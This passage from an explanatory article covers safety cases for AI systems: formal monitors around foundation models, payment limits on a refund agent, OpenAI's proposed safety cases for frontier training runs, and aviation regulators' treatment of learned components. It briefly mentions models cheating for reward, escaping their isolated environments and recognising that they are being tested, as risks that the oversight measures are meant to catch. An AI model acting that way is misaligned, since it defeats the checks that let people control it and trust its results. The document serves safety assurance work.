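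The formal guarantee then needs to cover the monitor and the simple controller, but not the foundation model. It still depends on correct information about the surroundings. A monitor that keeps a vehicle two metres from every pedestrian on its map doesn't protect a pedestrian the camera software has missed. Zheng and colleagues therefore want each component to report how uncertain it is, and to report "unknown" when it can't tell. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't measure how well the combined system would work.

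A payment system can limit a refund agent in the same way, but most open-ended advice has no comparable check, because neither software nor staff can quickly tell whether a long answer has left out something important.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough for a complex system, so several industries combine different kinds in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

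An airline might claim that its refund agent can't pay out more than £10,000 a month without a person's approval. If the payment system enforces that limit and the agent has no other way to pay, the claim holds however badly the model behaves. The airline might also claim that the agent applies the refund policy correctly in 99% of disputes. Evidence for this might include 300 test disputes without an error, but the airline also has to show that these resemble real disputes, that the graders would have noticed mistakes, and that it is still using the same model. A good safety case includes these assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

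In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

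OpenAI's proposal covers training, not deployment. The Indian Express reports that, under the proposal, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, test whether models can escape from their isolated environments, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which a run must stop. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, training would pause automatically. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

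Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder for one enthusiastic manager to push a run through, but the reviewers all work for the company. Assurance requires evidence that others can check, so an outside auditor would need access to the safety case and the records behind it.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, find significant limitations in the AI alignment community's work on safety cases. They want AI developers to learn more from the methods of established safety-critical industries. Safety cases have also failed in those industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. In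 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is. Reviewers can counter this by looking for ways the argument could be wrong.

OpenAI has since suggested that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed level of capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would base these levels on perplexity, a measure of prediction loss, together with other evaluations. Monitorability would be the main criterion for passing the first level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable through reinforcement learning without reaching the next level on this measure. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity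 values, because they come from the company's internal code.

### What regulators say about learned components

Aviation regulators are beginning to accept learned components, within narrow limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess a fixed system before it flies, but one that keeps learning needs continuing assurance.

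The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has developed the idea of learning assurance, which extends the usual checks on requirements and code to the training data, the training process and the trained model. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but excludes those that keep learning in operation. Developers must define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that the data adequately represent those conditions. The airport sign reader fits this approach because its designers could specify the distance, light and visibility and then collect suitable images.

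A language model may not count as learned AI, even though its parameters also stay fixed between updates, because its pretraining text comes from no defined set of operating conditions and a prompt can change its behaviour through in-context learning. An applicant would have to restrict the prompts and the task to those covered by suitable evidence, or arrange the other systems so that the aircraft's safety did not depend on the model's answer.
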